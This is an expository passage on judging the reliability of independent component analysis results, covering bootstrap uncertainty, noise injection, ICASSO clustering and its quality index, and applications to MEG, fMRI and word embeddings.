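An uncertainty estimate is only useful if it is large when the error is large. To check this, Meinecke and colleagues mixed pairs of speech and music signals, and pairs of signals without time structure, and added Gaussian noise of different strengths. Since they knew the sources, they could measure the true separation error as the angle between a component and its source. With JADE, the errors clustered near zero when the uncertainty was 0.015 and spread over a wide range when it was 0.177, close to the 0.21 for completely free axes. The average error rose with the uncertainty, and TDSEP gave similar results.

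In the next test they mixed five signals: two audio recordings, one channel of uniformly distributed noise and two of Gaussian noise. TDSEP used lags from 0 to 20. The uncertainties divided the channels differently for the two algorithms:

| Source | JADE | TDSEP |
|---|---|---|
| First audio signal | Reliable, error 0.15 | Reliable, error 0.00012 |
| Second audio signal | Reliable, error 0.14 | Reliable, error 0.000087 |
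| Uniform noise | Reliable | Unreliable |
| Gaussian noise (two channels) | Unreliable | Unreliable |

The algorithms' assumptions predict this result. Uniform noise is non-Gaussian but has no time structure, so only JADE can separate it from the Gaussian channels. TDSEP had lower uncertainties than JADE for the audio signals, and its errors were about a thousand times smaller. Meinecke and colleagues conclude that the best procedure here is to extract the audio signals with TDSEP and then apply JADE to what remains.

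JADE's two audio components were rated reliable despite errors of 0.15 and 0.14 radians (more than 8 degrees), so a low estimated uncertainty did not guarantee accuracy. The uncertainty estimates did correctly favour TDSEP for these signals. Stögbauer, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Least Dependent Component Analysis Based on Mutual Information*, ran a similar test with a sine wave, two speech signals, uniform noise and Gaussian noise. JADE again had trouble, mainly because one speech signal was nearly Gaussian and hard to tell from the Gaussian noise. TDSEP again failed to separate the two noise channels.

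Uncertainty can also vary over a recording. Meinecke and colleagues mixed two ten-second audio signals of 80,000 points each and corrupted part of the mixtures with Gaussian noise. They then estimated the uncertainty in windows of 1,000 points, moving the window 250 points at a time. The uncertainty rose in the noisy part and in a stretch of the last third where the two original signals happened to be correlated. The noise and the correlation both violate the ICA model, and the true error rose in both places too.

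Removing the unreliable blocks cut the overall separation error from 2.4 × 10⁻² to 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, or from about 1.4 degrees to 0.01. Those blocks did not fit the model and had pulled the components away from the sources, so removing them reduced the error even though discarding data normally increases sampling error. The gain would presumably be smaller in a recording with a little noise everywhere, because no part of it would be clean.

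### A brain recording

Meinecke and colleagues also applied the method to magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. For half an hour, a subject heard 30-second periods of music in the right ear, alternating with 30 seconds of silence. The recording had 49 channels but only 720 time points, one every 2.5 seconds. The researchers reduced the data to the 23 strongest principal components before separating the sources.

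None of the 23 JADE components had a low uncertainty. The size of the dataset makes this unsurprising. A rotation of 23 components has 253 angles, and with 720 points the standard error of a kurtosis estimate for Gaussian data is about 0.18, even if the points are independent. TDSEP, with lags from 0 to 50, gave three reliable components:

- a slow drift, which is always present in this kind of measurement;
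- an artefact of the measurement;
- a noisy rectangular wave that followed the switching between music and silence, with a correlation of 0.7 with the stimulus.

The third component also had a clear dipole pattern across the sensors. The best JADE component correlated with the stimulus at only about 0.3, roughly the same as the best principal component before ICA.

The correlation is good evidence for the stimulus component because TDSEP received no information about when the music played. But the other two reliable components were not brain activity, so identifying the response also required the stimulus record or some medical knowledge. Selecting components with low uncertainty still reduced the number to inspect from 23 to three. Meinecke and colleagues assume that more meaningful components are easier to estimate stably, and they accept that "meaningful" here includes artefacts. A later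 section discusses whether stability is evidence that a component is genuine.

### When components are unstable only as a group

A high uncertainty doesn't show where a component turns. Suppose that a mixture contains speech and two Gaussian noise signals, and that the angle variances are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Speech | Noise 1 | Noise 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | – | 0.001 | 0.001 |
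| Noise 1 | 0.001 | – | 0.2 |
| Noise 2 | 0.001 | 0.2 | – |

The uncertainty is 0.001 for speech and 0.2 for each noise component. The full table shows that the noise components rotate almost entirely towards each other, so the plane they span moves by only a few degrees, even though each component is unreliable on its own. In a larger table, every such group appears as a block of high variances surrounded by low ones, provided its components are listed next to each other.

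These blocks are candidates for multidimensional components, which are groups of signals that may depend on one another but are independent of all signals outside the group. Meinecke, Ziehe and colleagues (2002) used resampling to find both multidimensional and single components in *A resampling approach to estimate the stability of one-dimensional or multidimensional independent components*.

Components can form a block for different reasons. Two Gaussian noise signals form one, but so do a sine and a cosine of the same frequency, because together they trace a circle, which looks the same after any rotation. Unlike the noise signals, the sine and cosine are strongly dependent, since the value of one fixes the other up to sign. Stögbauer and colleagues tested both pairs using mutual information, a measure of dependence that is zero only if the signals are independent. It was close to zero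 for the Gaussian signals and far above zero for the sine and cosine. It makes sense to interpret the sine and cosine together because they are two phases of one oscillation, whereas the noise signals are grouped only because ICA cannot separate them.

### Adding noise instead of resampling

Every algorithm that uses time structure needs its own version of the bootstrap. The weights above work for lagged covariances, but not for algorithms that use other properties of the signals. Harmeling, Meinecke and Müller's *Analysing ICA Components by Injecting Noise* proposes a test that works with any ICA algorithm. The test weakens the structure that ICA relies on and checks which components the algorithm can still find.

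After the first separation, they mix each component y with fresh Gaussian noise n of the same power:

ỹ = cos(χ) y + sin(χ) n

The angle χ sets the amount of noise, from none at 0 degrees to pure noise at 90, without changing the total power. The chosen angle is 22.5 degrees, at which noise supplies 15 percent of the power. By the rules for sums of independent variables, an excess kurtosis of 3 falls to 2.2. The noise also flattens each component's spectrum and evens out changes in its variance over time, so it weakens all three kinds of structure that ICA algorithms commonly use.

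The method then remixes the noisy components with a random matrix and runs the algorithm again. For each original component, it finds the smallest angle to any of the new ones, and takes the root mean square of this angle over many repetitions. Order and sign don't affect the result. The random remixing keeps algorithms that depend on their starting point from starting next to the old solution.

A grouping matrix replaces the table of angle variances. It is the average of |U|ᵀ|U| over all repetitions, where |U| holds the absolute weights of the original components in the new ones. If two components rotate by an angle t in their plane, the off-diagonal entry of |U|ᵀ|U| is |sin 2t|, which is 0 without rotation and 1 at 45 degrees. If all angles are equally likely, this entry averages 0.64.

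Harmeling and colleagues tested this on seven signals: speech, music, a sine, a cosine, uniform noise and two channels of Gaussian noise. Besides JADE and TDSEP, they used an algorithm that relies only on changes in variance over time. All three recovered speech and music with angles of at most 0.0002 radians. For the other five signals, the grouping matrices showed different blocks:

| Structure used | Groups among the other five signals |
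|---|---|
| Non-Gaussianity (JADE) | Uniform noise alone; sine and cosine; two Gaussian noises |
| Spectra (TDSEP) | Sine and cosine; all three noises |
| Changes in variance | All five together |

The algorithms based on spectra and on changes in variance gave similar angles for the individual components, so the difference between them appeared only in the grouping matrix. The groups follow from the properties of the signals. For example, the sine and cosine have the same spectrum, but the noise has a different one.

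Noise injection has less theory behind it than the bootstrap. *Independent component analysis and beyond* (Harmeling, 2004) gives a partial justification by treating the deviation from the original solution as a function of the noise. The deviation is at its minimum, zero, when there is no noise, so its slope there is also zero. For weak noise, the average deviation is therefore proportional to the curvature at that point times the square of the noise level. High curvature means that small changes in the data change the components a lot. *Injecting noise for analysing the stability of ICA components* (Harmeling, Meinecke and Müller, 2004) accordingly describes the method as a Monte Carlo approximation of curvature.

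That argument concerns sensitivity to added noise, which isn't the same as sampling error. To compare the two, Harmeling measured how much the components varied across 100 different excerpts from the same sound sequences, then estimated this variation from one excerpt by noise injection. The estimates correlated with the measured variation for all three algorithms. He chose an angle of 22.5 degrees because it made the two roughly agree in size, and he could not prove the relationship in general. In other data, the ranking of the components is probably more trustworthy than the angles.

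Noise injection also gave a plausible result on five seconds of heart recordings from a pregnant woman, with eight electrodes on her abdomen and thorax. JADE found six stable components, with angles from 0.0011 to 0.0074 radians, while the other two algorithms did much worse. In the MEG test, by contrast, TDSEP was the better choice. Four of the eight JADE components contained the mother's heartbeat and two contained the fetus's. Only two of the eight were unstable, so at least two of the mother's four must have been stable. Stögbauer and colleagues applied their own algorithm to such a recording and found that its first two components both contained the mother's heartbeat and were clearly dependent. A stable direction may therefore be only part of a larger source.

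### Errors that resampling misses

A bootstrap variance measures scatter around the original solution, so it doesn't include an error that all the samples share. Sensor noise can cause such an error. Stögbauer and colleagues mixed two uniform sources, added noise to the recordings and plotted the mutual information between the outputs for every rotation angle. More noise flattened the curve and moved its minimum away from the correct angle. The flatter curve increases the scatter between bootstrap samples, but every sample has the same shift. In the tests of Meinecke and colleagues, uncertainty still tracked the true error, perhaps because noise causes both the scatter and the shift, though a different fault could shift a component without making it scatter.

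The method can also miss a completely different solution. Suppose the first run stops at a wrong direction that attracts nearby estimates, like those Wei found for two-peaked sources. The bootstrap samples come from the signals of that run, so an algorithm that starts from these signals without rotating them begins every new search at the wrong solution. If the samples resemble the original data, most searches will end close by and the estimated uncertainty will be low. Starting from random rotations gives the algorithm a chance to find another optimum. In the five-source test of Stögbauer and colleagues, some starting points left FastICA stuck in a local minimum.

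Stögbauer and colleagues suggest instead rotating each pair of components from 0 to 90 degrees, computing the mutual information at each angle, and subtracting the minimum from the average. A difference near zero means that the mutual information barely changes with the angle, so the pair's axes are undetermined. This measure includes angles far from the solution, but two equally deep minima can still produce a large difference, so ruling out a second solution requires inspecting the curve of mutual information against angle. The measure also tests only one pair at a time, so it can miss a better solution that requires rotating several pairs together.

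Even when some bootstrap samples reach another solution, the variance doesn't show it clearly. Suppose 90 percent of the samples return the original components almost exactly, while 10 percent return components turned by 45 degrees. The mean squared angle is 0.062 square radians, which corresponds to a typical error of 14 degrees, although no sample is close to that. A broad scatter around a single solution could give the same number. Telling the two cases apart requires keeping the individual estimates and checking whether they form separate groups, as Himberg and Hyvärinen do by clustering them.

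## ICASSO: clustering the estimates from many runs

ICASSO, which Himberg and Hyvärinen released in 2003, runs FastICA many times, pools all the estimated components and groups similar ones into clusters. Estimates of a component that appears in nearly every run form a tight cluster, while estimates that change from run to run stay scattered. *Validating the independent components of neuroimaging time series via clustering and visualization* (Himberg, Hyvärinen and Esposito, 2004) presented the method to brain imaging researchers.

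### From runs to clusters

The user first chooses the FastICA settings, the number of runs, and whether to vary the starting weights, the bootstrap sample or both. In the original MATLAB package, the function that runs the whole procedure in one step always varies both, according to the function list that Himberg and Hyvärinen published with it. The Python version described in stabilized-ica's *sica.base.StabilizedICA* varies only the starting weights unless the user asks for a bootstrap, so a high score under its default settings is evidence only of algorithmic stability.

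If each of 15 runs returns 20 components, there are 300 estimates and 44,850 pairs of estimates. ICASSO defines the similarity σ of two estimates as their absolute correlation, which it takes from the matrix WΣWᵀ described earlier, with Σ computed from the original data.

This shortcut gives correlations only if every estimate has unit variance on the original data. A bootstrap estimate has unit variance on its own resample instead. *Comparing the reliability of different ICA algorithms for fMRI analysis* (2022) notes that bootstrapping therefore requires an extra normalisation. Dividing each entry by the square root of the product of the two estimates' variances on the original data is enough.

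The clustering starts with every estimate in a cluster of its own and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The distance between two estimates is 1 − σ, and the distance between two clusters is the average over all pairs with one estimate in each. Statisticians call this rule average linkage. Suppose that estimates a and b have a similarity of 0.9, b and c also have 0.9, and a and c have 0.62. Once a and b have merged, three common rules give different distances from that cluster to c:

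| Rule | Pairs it uses | Distance to c |
|---|---|---|
| Single linkage | Closest pair | 0.10 |
| Average linkage | All pairs | 0.24 |
| Complete linkage | Most distant pair | 0.38 |

Single linkage can join very different estimates through a chain of intermediate ones. Himberg and Hyvärinen rejected it because it is generally more sensitive to noise. In their experiments, complete linkage merged clusters inconsistently when they asked for fewer clusters than the data had dimensions.

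The merging produces a tree, and cutting it at any level partitions the estimates into L clusters. By default, L equals the dimension of the data after any PCA reduction. The user can choose another number, even one larger than the number of components per run. For example, Aalto University's *Icasso documentation* describes extracting a single component in each run and obtaining several clusters, because different runs may find different components.

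More runs are better in principle, but they slow down the clustering. Aalto University puts the practical limit at 1,000 to 2,000 estimates and suggests 50 runs for 15 components, which gives 750 estimates.

ICASSO reports one estimate from each cluster, the centrotype, which has the largest total similarity to the others in its cluster. In the example above, b is the centrotype because its total is 1.80, while a and c have 1.52 each. One can also average the estimates, but their signs have to agree first, since an estimate and its negative have a similarity of one but average to zero.

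Himberg and Hyvärinen consider a centrotype more reliable than an estimate from an arbitrary run. However, a full set of centrotypes may combine estimates from different runs. The components of a single FastICA run are exactly uncorrelated over the data used in that run, but centrotypes usually aren't, so anyone who needs uncorrelated components has to adjust the centrotypes afterwards.

The package also plots the estimates as points in a plane, with a polygon around each cluster and lines between similar estimates. The plot uses √(1 − σ) as the distance, which makes differences among tight clusters easier to see. For example, similarities of 0.99 and 0.96 become distances of 0.1 and 0.2, whereas 1 − σ would give 0.01 and 0.04.

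### The quality index

Each cluster receives a quality index, Iq, which is the average similarity inside the cluster minus the average similarity to all estimates outside it. For a cluster C with m of the K estimates, Himberg and Hyvärinen print the formula as

Iq(C) = (1/m²) Σ σᵢⱼ − (1/(m(K − m))) Σ σᵢₗ

The first sum runs over all i and j in C, and the second over all i in C and l outside C. An ideal cluster, with identical estimates inside and no correlation with anything outside, has an Iq of 1.

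Take two clusters of three estimates. In the first, different estimates have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, and in the second 0.5. Estimates outside the cluster have a similarity of 0.1 in both cases. The first sum has nine terms: six for pairs of different estimates, since each pair counts twice, and three for the similarity of each estimate to itself, which is always 1. This gives

tight cluster: (3 × 1 + 6 × 0.95)/9 − 0.1 = 0.87
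loose cluster: (3 × 1 + 6 × 0.5)/9 − 0.1 = 0.57

Counting self-similarity raises both scores. Without it they would be 0.85 and 0.40. In general it adds (1 − s)/m, where s is the average similarity between different estimates in the cluster, so it helps small, loose clusters most. The table shows the printed formula for clusters of various sizes, again with an outside similarity of 0.1:

| Estimates in the cluster | s = 0.1 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.95 |
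|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| 15 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Any size, self-similarity left out | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.85 |

The estimates in the column for s = 0.1 are no more similar to each other than to the rest, so they don't form a cluster. Yet a group of three scores 0.3, while a group of 15 scores 0.06. Scores from three runs and from 50 runs therefore aren't comparable, except for very tight clusters. The formula also gives an absurdly high score to a cluster with a single member. An estimate that never recurred would score 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, which is higher than the score for a cluster of three nearly identical estimates.

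The MATLAB package avoids this. According to its function list, the index is undefined for a cluster with one member. This could be because the package leaves out self-similarity, since such a cluster has no pairs of different estimates, or because it has a special rule for single estimates. The user guide for the Python version, stabilized-ica's *Icasso algorithm*, gives the 2003 formula with self-similarity included. Another Python package, robustica, also cites the 2003 paper as the basis of its index. With the 15 or more runs that most users choose, the two ways of counting differ by at most 0.06 in this example. With only three to five runs, leaving self-similarity out would be safer.

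A bigger problem is that the formula doesn't include the number of runs. Suppose only three of 15 runs find a component, in nearly identical form. If those three estimates form their own cluster, its Iq can be close to 1. *Exploring Frequency-Dependent Brain Networks from Ongoing EEG Using Spatial ICA* (2020) interprets an Iq near 1 as a sign that almost every run extracted the component. That is correct only if the cluster contains about as many estimates as there were runs, so each Iq should be reported with the size of its cluster.

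### The 2003 test on a brain recording

Himberg and Hyvärinen tried the package on a two-minute MEG recording with 122 channels and 17,730 time points. The recording contained known disturbances from eye movements, heartbeats, biting and a digital watch. PCA reduced the 122 channels to 20 dimensions, partly to remove noise. Runs that differ only in their seed share this reduction, so agreement between them can't show whether PCA discarded anything important.

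There were three settings, each with 15 FastICA runs at a time. The first used new starting weights and kurtosis, the second replaced kurtosis with a contrast based on the hyperbolic tangent, and the third returned to kurtosis and added bootstrap samples. For one analysis with the first setting, Himberg and Hyvärinen cut the tree at 20 clusters and ranked them by Iq. The scores dropped noticeably after about the first ten clusters. Earlier studies provided explanations for some of the 11 most robust:

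| Cluster | Explanation |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Eye movements |
| 3 | Heartbeat |
| 4 | Unknown |
| 5 and 6 | Muscle activity from biting |
| 7 | Digital watch |
| 8 to 11 | Unknown |

All six estimates of strong artefacts with known causes ranked among the best 11 of 20 by Iq. This is some evidence that the ranking is useful, since there would be no reason to expect it if Iq were unrelated to the sources. But strong artefacts are the easiest test because they are large and far from Gaussian, so the result is weaker evidence that the ranking is useful for weak brain signals.

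When Himberg and Hyvärinen repeated the analysis, the same four clusters always ranked highest, and only the top two occasionally swapped places. Cluster 4 was therefore as reproducible as the eye movements and the heartbeat under all three settings, but nobody could identify it, and Himberg and Hyvärinen called it extremely interesting for that reason. It might be brain activity, an artefact that nobody had recorded separately, or a product of the preprocessing, and more runs on this recording wouldn't show which.

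The biting components had a known cause, but they were less reliable in some repetitions, especially when the contrast function was the hyperbolic tangent. Because their stability depended partly on the contrast function, a strict stability cutoff could have removed a real source from one analysis and kept it in another.

### How many clusters

The drop in the scores suggested that fewer than 20 clusters might describe the estimates better. Himberg and Hyvärinen compared five indices meant to find the natural number of clusters and got different results. The R-index, which is lowest when clusters are compact and well separated, was lowest at nine clusters, with a second local minimum at 13. One variant of Dunn's index, another measure of separation, was best at 12 clusters, and a second variant was best at 21. The remaining two indices gave two clusters in every experiment, so Himberg and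 Hyvärinen considered them useless here.

The number of clusters made little difference to the most robust components. Reducing it from 20 to 13 left the first 11 clusters unchanged and merged the other nine into two large groups. These groups could be subspaces in which ICA can't determine the axes, like the plane of two Gaussian sources, but a cluster plot alone doesn't establish that. The package displays the R-index, and the user chooses the number of clusters. Aalto University warns that the index is dubious when the estimates have a complicated structure.

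The number of components in each run is a separate choice with larger consequences. Adding a component in ICA can change all the others, whereas in PCA the earlier ones stay the same. According to stabilized-ica, using too few components can merge different sources into one, and using too many can split a source into noisy parts.

The package offers a method by Kairov and colleagues for choosing the number of components. It repeats the procedure for a range of numbers, such as 2 to 100, and plots the sorted Iq values for each. The user then looks for a point beyond which additional components are mostly unstable. Kairov and colleagues developed this rule empirically on gene expression data, and according to the package's guide, other data may not show a clear turning point. The rule may also remove a source that is hard to estimate, along with the noise, if that source falls beyond the chosen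 number.

### When a cluster contains two estimates from one run

Average linkage ignores which run an estimate came from, so a cluster may contain several components from the same run. Pendse, Borsook and Becerra (2011) list this among the limitations of ICASSO in *A Simple and Objective Method for Reproducible Resting State Network (RSN) Detection*. Components from the same run are uncorrelated, so they can't be estimates of the same underlying component.

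This can happen when two sources are Gaussian. Suppose 18 of 20 components recur exactly in each of 15 runs, while the last two span a plane in which their axes are random in every run. The plane then contains 30 estimates. If they are evenly spread and the clustering divides them into two halves of 90 degrees, each run contributes one estimate to each half. The average similarity between two estimates in the same half is 8/π², or 0.81. Including each estimate's similarity to itself and subtracting the small average similarity to estimates outside the cluster gives an Iq of 0.80 for both clusters, even though the data contain no information about either axis.

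The division may also be uneven, for instance into 60 and 120 degrees. The smaller cluster then has ten estimates and an Iq of about 0.89. The larger has 20 estimates, including two each from five of the runs, and an Iq of about 0.70. One component therefore looks much better than the other, although both are equally arbitrary. The angle variance from the previous section would be high for both.

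Two other ICASSO outputs, the cluster sizes and the plot, reveal the problem. The clusters contain 10 and 20 estimates instead of 15 each, and the plot shows many lines between them because estimates in different clusters have an average similarity of about 0.5. This similarity barely lowers the Iq, which averages over all the estimates outside the cluster, most of which belong to the 18 unrelated components. A higher-dimensional free subspace would be easier to notice, because its estimates would spread over more directions and have a lower Iq.

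Several later methods change or replace the clustering. *Ranking and averaging independent component analysis by reproducibility (RAICAR)* (Yang, LaConte and colleagues, 2007) introduced a method for functional MRI that forms each group from exactly one component per run. As Pendse and colleagues describe it, the algorithm finds the most similar pair of components from two different runs, adds the best match from every other run, removes the group and repeats the process with the remaining components. In their version, the reproducibility score is the average similarity over all pairs in the group, excluding self-similarity.

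Unlike Iq, RAICAR's score falls when some runs miss a component. Suppose ten of 15 runs return a component exactly, while the other five return nothing related to it. The ten estimates can form an ICASSO cluster with an Iq near 1. RAICAR has to include a component from each of the other five runs, so only 45 of the 105 pairs have a similarity of 1, and the score is 0.43 if the rest are zero. But RAICAR would still give the two free axes in the plane about 0.81 each, because every run has an estimate within 45 degrees of the first.

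Clustering can also leave some estimates out. Algorithms with a fixed number of clusters, such as the one in ICASSO, assign every estimate to a cluster, whereas DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions, labels isolated estimates as noise. Anglada-Girotto, Miravet-Verde and colleagues (2022), in *robustica*, compared six clustering algorithms on 43 gene expression datasets, with 100 runs of 100 components for each. DBSCAN had the highest median silhouette score, 0.95. The score measures how much closer estimates are to their own cluster than to others, and its maximum is 1.

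Part of this advantage is expected, because an algorithm that can discard difficult estimates should produce tidier clusters. Robustica also addresses the main gap in Iq by setting DBSCAN's minimum number of neighbouring estimates to half the number of runs by default, so a component that appears in only a few runs normally counts as noise.

The number of components that count as robust still depends partly on how the program measures distance. In 530 brain tumour samples, Anglada-Girotto and colleagues found 94 robust components with Euclidean distance, after aligning the signs, and 63 with a distance based on correlation. The additional components tended to have lower silhouette scores, although one of them was associated with mutations in a known cancer gene.

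Another option is to use the clusters only to choose a run. *Cross-ISI for Consistent Run Selection*, a web page from a laboratory at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, criticises centrotypes because a single estimate cannot represent a cluster that mixes different components. GIFT, a widely used toolbox for functional MRI, therefore keeps only clusters with an acceptable size and Iq, and returns the single run whose components are closest to their centrotypes. The returned components all belong to one decomposition, but they omit any component that did not appear in that run, even if it appeared in most other runs.

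UMBC also warns against preferring an algorithm just because it always returns the same answer. Such algorithms often return worse solutions. More flexible algorithms vary more between runs because they have more local optima.

### Where the 0.8 threshold comes from

Many studies accept a component if its Iq exceeds 0.8, but the 2003 paper gives no threshold. Himberg and Hyvärinen ranked the clusters, looked for a bend in the scores and recommended inspecting the plot.

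Later papers mostly justify the threshold by citing other papers. *Data-driven analysis of kappa opioid receptor binding in major depressive disorder* (Smart, Yttredahl and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work that used 0.8 for positron emission tomography and functional MRI. *Symmetric data-driven fusion of diffusion tensor MRI* (2023) sets its threshold at 0.9 on the grounds that most studies use a value between 0.8 and 0.9. Neither paper derives the value from an error rate or a test with known sources, so 0.8 seems to be a convention.

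In the plane example, two components with completely undetermined axes scored almost exactly 0.8. With 50 components instead of 20, they would score 0.81 and pass. A threshold of 0.9 would exclude them, but it could also exclude a genuine source that is hard to estimate from a short recording.

The same value can also mean different things in different studies. *Exploring Frequency-Dependent Brain Networks* and *Symmetric data-driven fusion* both describe correlating the squared source estimates instead of the estimates themselves. For jointly Gaussian signals, squaring turns a correlation of 0.9 into 0.81. The change will differ for ICA sources, which aren't Gaussian, but there is no reason to expect the same cutoff to suit both measures.

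The threshold made no difference for Smart and colleagues, because all three of their components scored above 0.95 over 20 runs that differed only in their starting weights. The team also extracted three components from the same scans using 49 brain regions in place of individual image points. One component from the image points resembled one from the regions, but the correlation between their spatial patterns was only 0.28. The components barely changed across seeds within one analysis, but they changed considerably when the data were summarised differently.

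Pendse and colleagues propose replacing the fixed cutoff with a significance test. They note that reproducibility scores are much lower across different people than across repeated runs on one person, so no single cutoff suits both. Their method, RAICAR-N, pools the components from all runs, randomly regroups them into artificial runs, and applies RAICAR again. Repeating this many times gives the scores to expect when a component's run carries no information. A component's p-value is the share of these scores at least as high as its own. Hyvärinen developed a different significance test, ISCTEST, for components from separate datasets.

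The shuffled scores are fairly easy to exceed when the components come from repeated runs on the same data. If 15 runs all return the same 20 components, shuffling leaves about a third of the artificial runs without a copy of any given component, and its matched group typically scores around 0.4. The two free components in the plane score 0.81, so they would easily pass this test.

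## What repeated runs of ICA and classical sparse coding show

Published results differ widely on how often components reappear across runs. In one comparison of ICA algorithms on brain scans, ten runs of the best algorithm were enough to recover nearly the same components each time. In an MEG study, ICASSO's output still varied when each analysis combined 500 runs. The studies used different algorithms, data and measures of agreement.

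### Nine algorithms on two fMRI scans

Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks slow changes in blood oxygen across the brain. *Comparing the reliability of different ICA algorithms for fMRI analysis* tested nine algorithms on scans of two people: a patient with a brain injury who received electrical stimulation of the lower back, and a healthy man who imagined and then performed foot movements. Each scan had about 120 images. A standard model selection rule suggested 12 components for the patient's data and eight for the healthy man's.

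Five of the algorithms, including JADE, return the same result every time. The other four start from random values: Infomax, a popular choice for fMRI; FastICA; EVD, which uses an eigenvalue decomposition; and COMBI, which combines two other algorithms. For each of these four, the team ran ICASSO once with 10 runs, once with 20, and so on up to 100, changing only the starting values. The stimulation data gave these results:

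| | Infomax | FastICA | EVD | COMBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best median Iq | 0.984 | 0.952 | 0.967 | 0.919 |
| Clusters of the wrong size (out of 120) | 0 | 21 | 2 | 48 |
| Lowest correlation between ICASSO results | 0.969 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.442 |
| Median correlation with Infomax | – | 0.997 | 0.518 | 0.991 |

A cluster has the wrong size if its number of estimates differs from the number of runs. For the third row, the team took each algorithm's result with the best median Iq and matched its components to those of the other nine results by correlating their brain maps.

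Infomax was the most repeatable by cluster size, but its lead in Iq was less certain. The four algorithms' Iq values did not differ significantly on the stimulation data (p = 0.17), and Infomax was not significantly better than FastICA on the movement data (p = 0.34). COMBI's median Iq overstates its repeatability, because four of its ten results contained single-member clusters, for which Iq is undefined, so the team chose the best median from the other six.

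FastICA's lowest correlation, 0.005, is lower than two ordinary runs should produce. If both runs return 12 uncorrelated components of the same 12-dimensional data, the squared correlations between one component and all 12 from the other run sum to one, so the largest absolute correlation must be at least 0.29. ICASSO can fall below this limit because its centrotypes come from different runs, so a set of them may contain one component twice and miss another. A reversed sign could also explain the low value. The team describes choosing the highest correlation, not the highest absolute one, so a component returned with its sign reversed would appear to have no match.

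EVD's components barely changed between runs, but they were very different from those of Infomax. Some of the algorithms with no random variation also produced different components from Infomax. On the stimulation data, the median correlation with Infomax was 0.96 for JADE, but only 0.71 for AMUSE and 0.66 for ERICA. Each of these algorithms is perfectly repeatable, but they can't all be right. The comparison doesn't establish that Infomax is right either, since the team chose it as the reference for its repeatability. FastICA's components closely matched those of Infomax, but the two algorithms optimise closely related quantities and may share errors.

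On the movement data, EVD's best median Iq was 0.924, the lowest of the four, but its ICASSO results all correlated with one another above 0.998. Individual runs can therefore vary while the centrotypes stay nearly the same.

The team concludes that ten Infomax runs are enough, because neither Iq nor the brain maps changed significantly with more runs. Yang and colleagues had earlier found that FastICA needed no more than 20 runs. But a rare failure can go unseen in a small number of runs. On the stimulation data, all of FastICA's clusters had the right size with up to 30 runs, but with more than 30, every ICASSO result had at least two clusters of the wrong size. If 3 percent of runs fail, there is a 74 percent chance that ten runs will all succeed, but only a 22 percent chance that 50 will.

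### When ICASSO's own output varies

The fMRI team ran ICASSO only once at each number of runs. *Data-driven MEG analysis to extract fMRI resting-state networks* (Pelzer, Sharma and Florin, 2024) repeated the whole ICASSO procedure with the same settings. The study tested which methods could find resting-state networks in MEG. These networks are groups of brain regions whose activity rises and falls together while a person rests, and researchers know them mainly from fMRI.

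Each of the 23 subjects had 30 minutes of MEG and 30 minutes of fMRI. Pelzer and colleagues split the MEG signals into five frequency bands and calculated how the strength of oscillations in each band changed from second to second. They then joined the recordings of all subjects, reduced the data to 30 principal components and applied FastICA.

Pelzer and colleagues ran ICASSO four times on the same data for each frequency band, with 500 FastICA runs from random starting points each time. In each repetition, they looked for the component whose map best matched each fMRI network. The best correlations varied so much that a network could match one band in one repetition and another band in the next. Earlier studies had disagreed about which band characterises the default mode network, a resting-state network. Pelzer and colleagues think random starting points may explain part of such disagreements.

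ICASSO's output must have changed, because identical components would have correlated identically with the fMRI maps. How much it changed is less clear, because each repetition was compared with the fMRI maps, not with the other repetitions. The matches were also weak. In a separate analysis with single FastICA runs on bootstrap samples of the subjects, the average correlation with the fMRI networks was 0.24. If several components match a network about equally badly, a small change in the components can change which one matches best.

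More runs might not help. If two of the sources are Gaussian, the clustering divides the plane they span arbitrarily, as in the earlier example. A second set of 500 runs may divide it differently, with centrotypes up to 45 degrees from the first ones. Cluster sizes and plots from the four repetitions could help show whether something similar happened in the MEG data.

Pelzer and colleagues got better matches from singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA with a unique solution. Its average correlation with the fMRI networks, an independent measurement of the same people's brains, was 0.37. This comparison is useful because a unique solution can still be wrong.

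It is hard to say why ICASSO did so much better on fMRI than on MEG, because the two analyses differed in several ways. The fMRI analysis looked for at most 12 components whose maps were independent across tens of thousands of image points. The MEG analysis looked for components that were independent over time, in 30 dimensions, using slowly changing signals from 23 people. The number of runs that was enough for the fMRI study is therefore a poor guide to how many the MEG study needed.

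### Word vectors and sentence vectors

ICA can also be applied to vectors that represent words. Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, made an early attempt to measure how stable the components are. They used FastText, which gives each word a fixed vector of 300 numbers, and took 50,000 words each from English, Japanese and Chinese. Many components have a recognisable theme, such as an English one with its highest values for "boat", "sail" and "buoy".

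Li and colleagues ran ICA ten times per language and had ICASSO form 300 clusters:

| | Clusters with Iq above 0.8 | Share of all clusters |
|---|---|---|
| English | 118 | 39% |
| Chinese | 104 | 35% |
| Japanese | 64 | 21% |

The scores dropped clearly below 0.8, the usual threshold. Most components fell below it even though each language supplied 50,000 words, possibly because some directions in the word vectors are close to Gaussian. The difference between languages is harder to explain. Li and colleagues suggest that Japanese came out lower than Chinese partly because each Chinese word in their dictionary corresponds to more English words.

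They also used a significance test by Hyvärinen and Ramkumar to look for components that recur across languages. They applied it to 118 components from each language, including 54 Japanese and 14 Chinese ones that had not exceeded 0.8. Of these 354 components, 120 formed 47 groups, 26 of which had members from all three languages. One shared theme was fishing and boats. Five people who knew all three languages judged whether the grouped components were similar enough in meaning, but they often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

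More recent embedding models produce a vector for a whole sentence. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, applied ICA to English sentences and their translations. If a model represents a sentence's language along one direction, one component should differ much more than the others between a sentence and its translation. Myntti and colleagues call this the peak.

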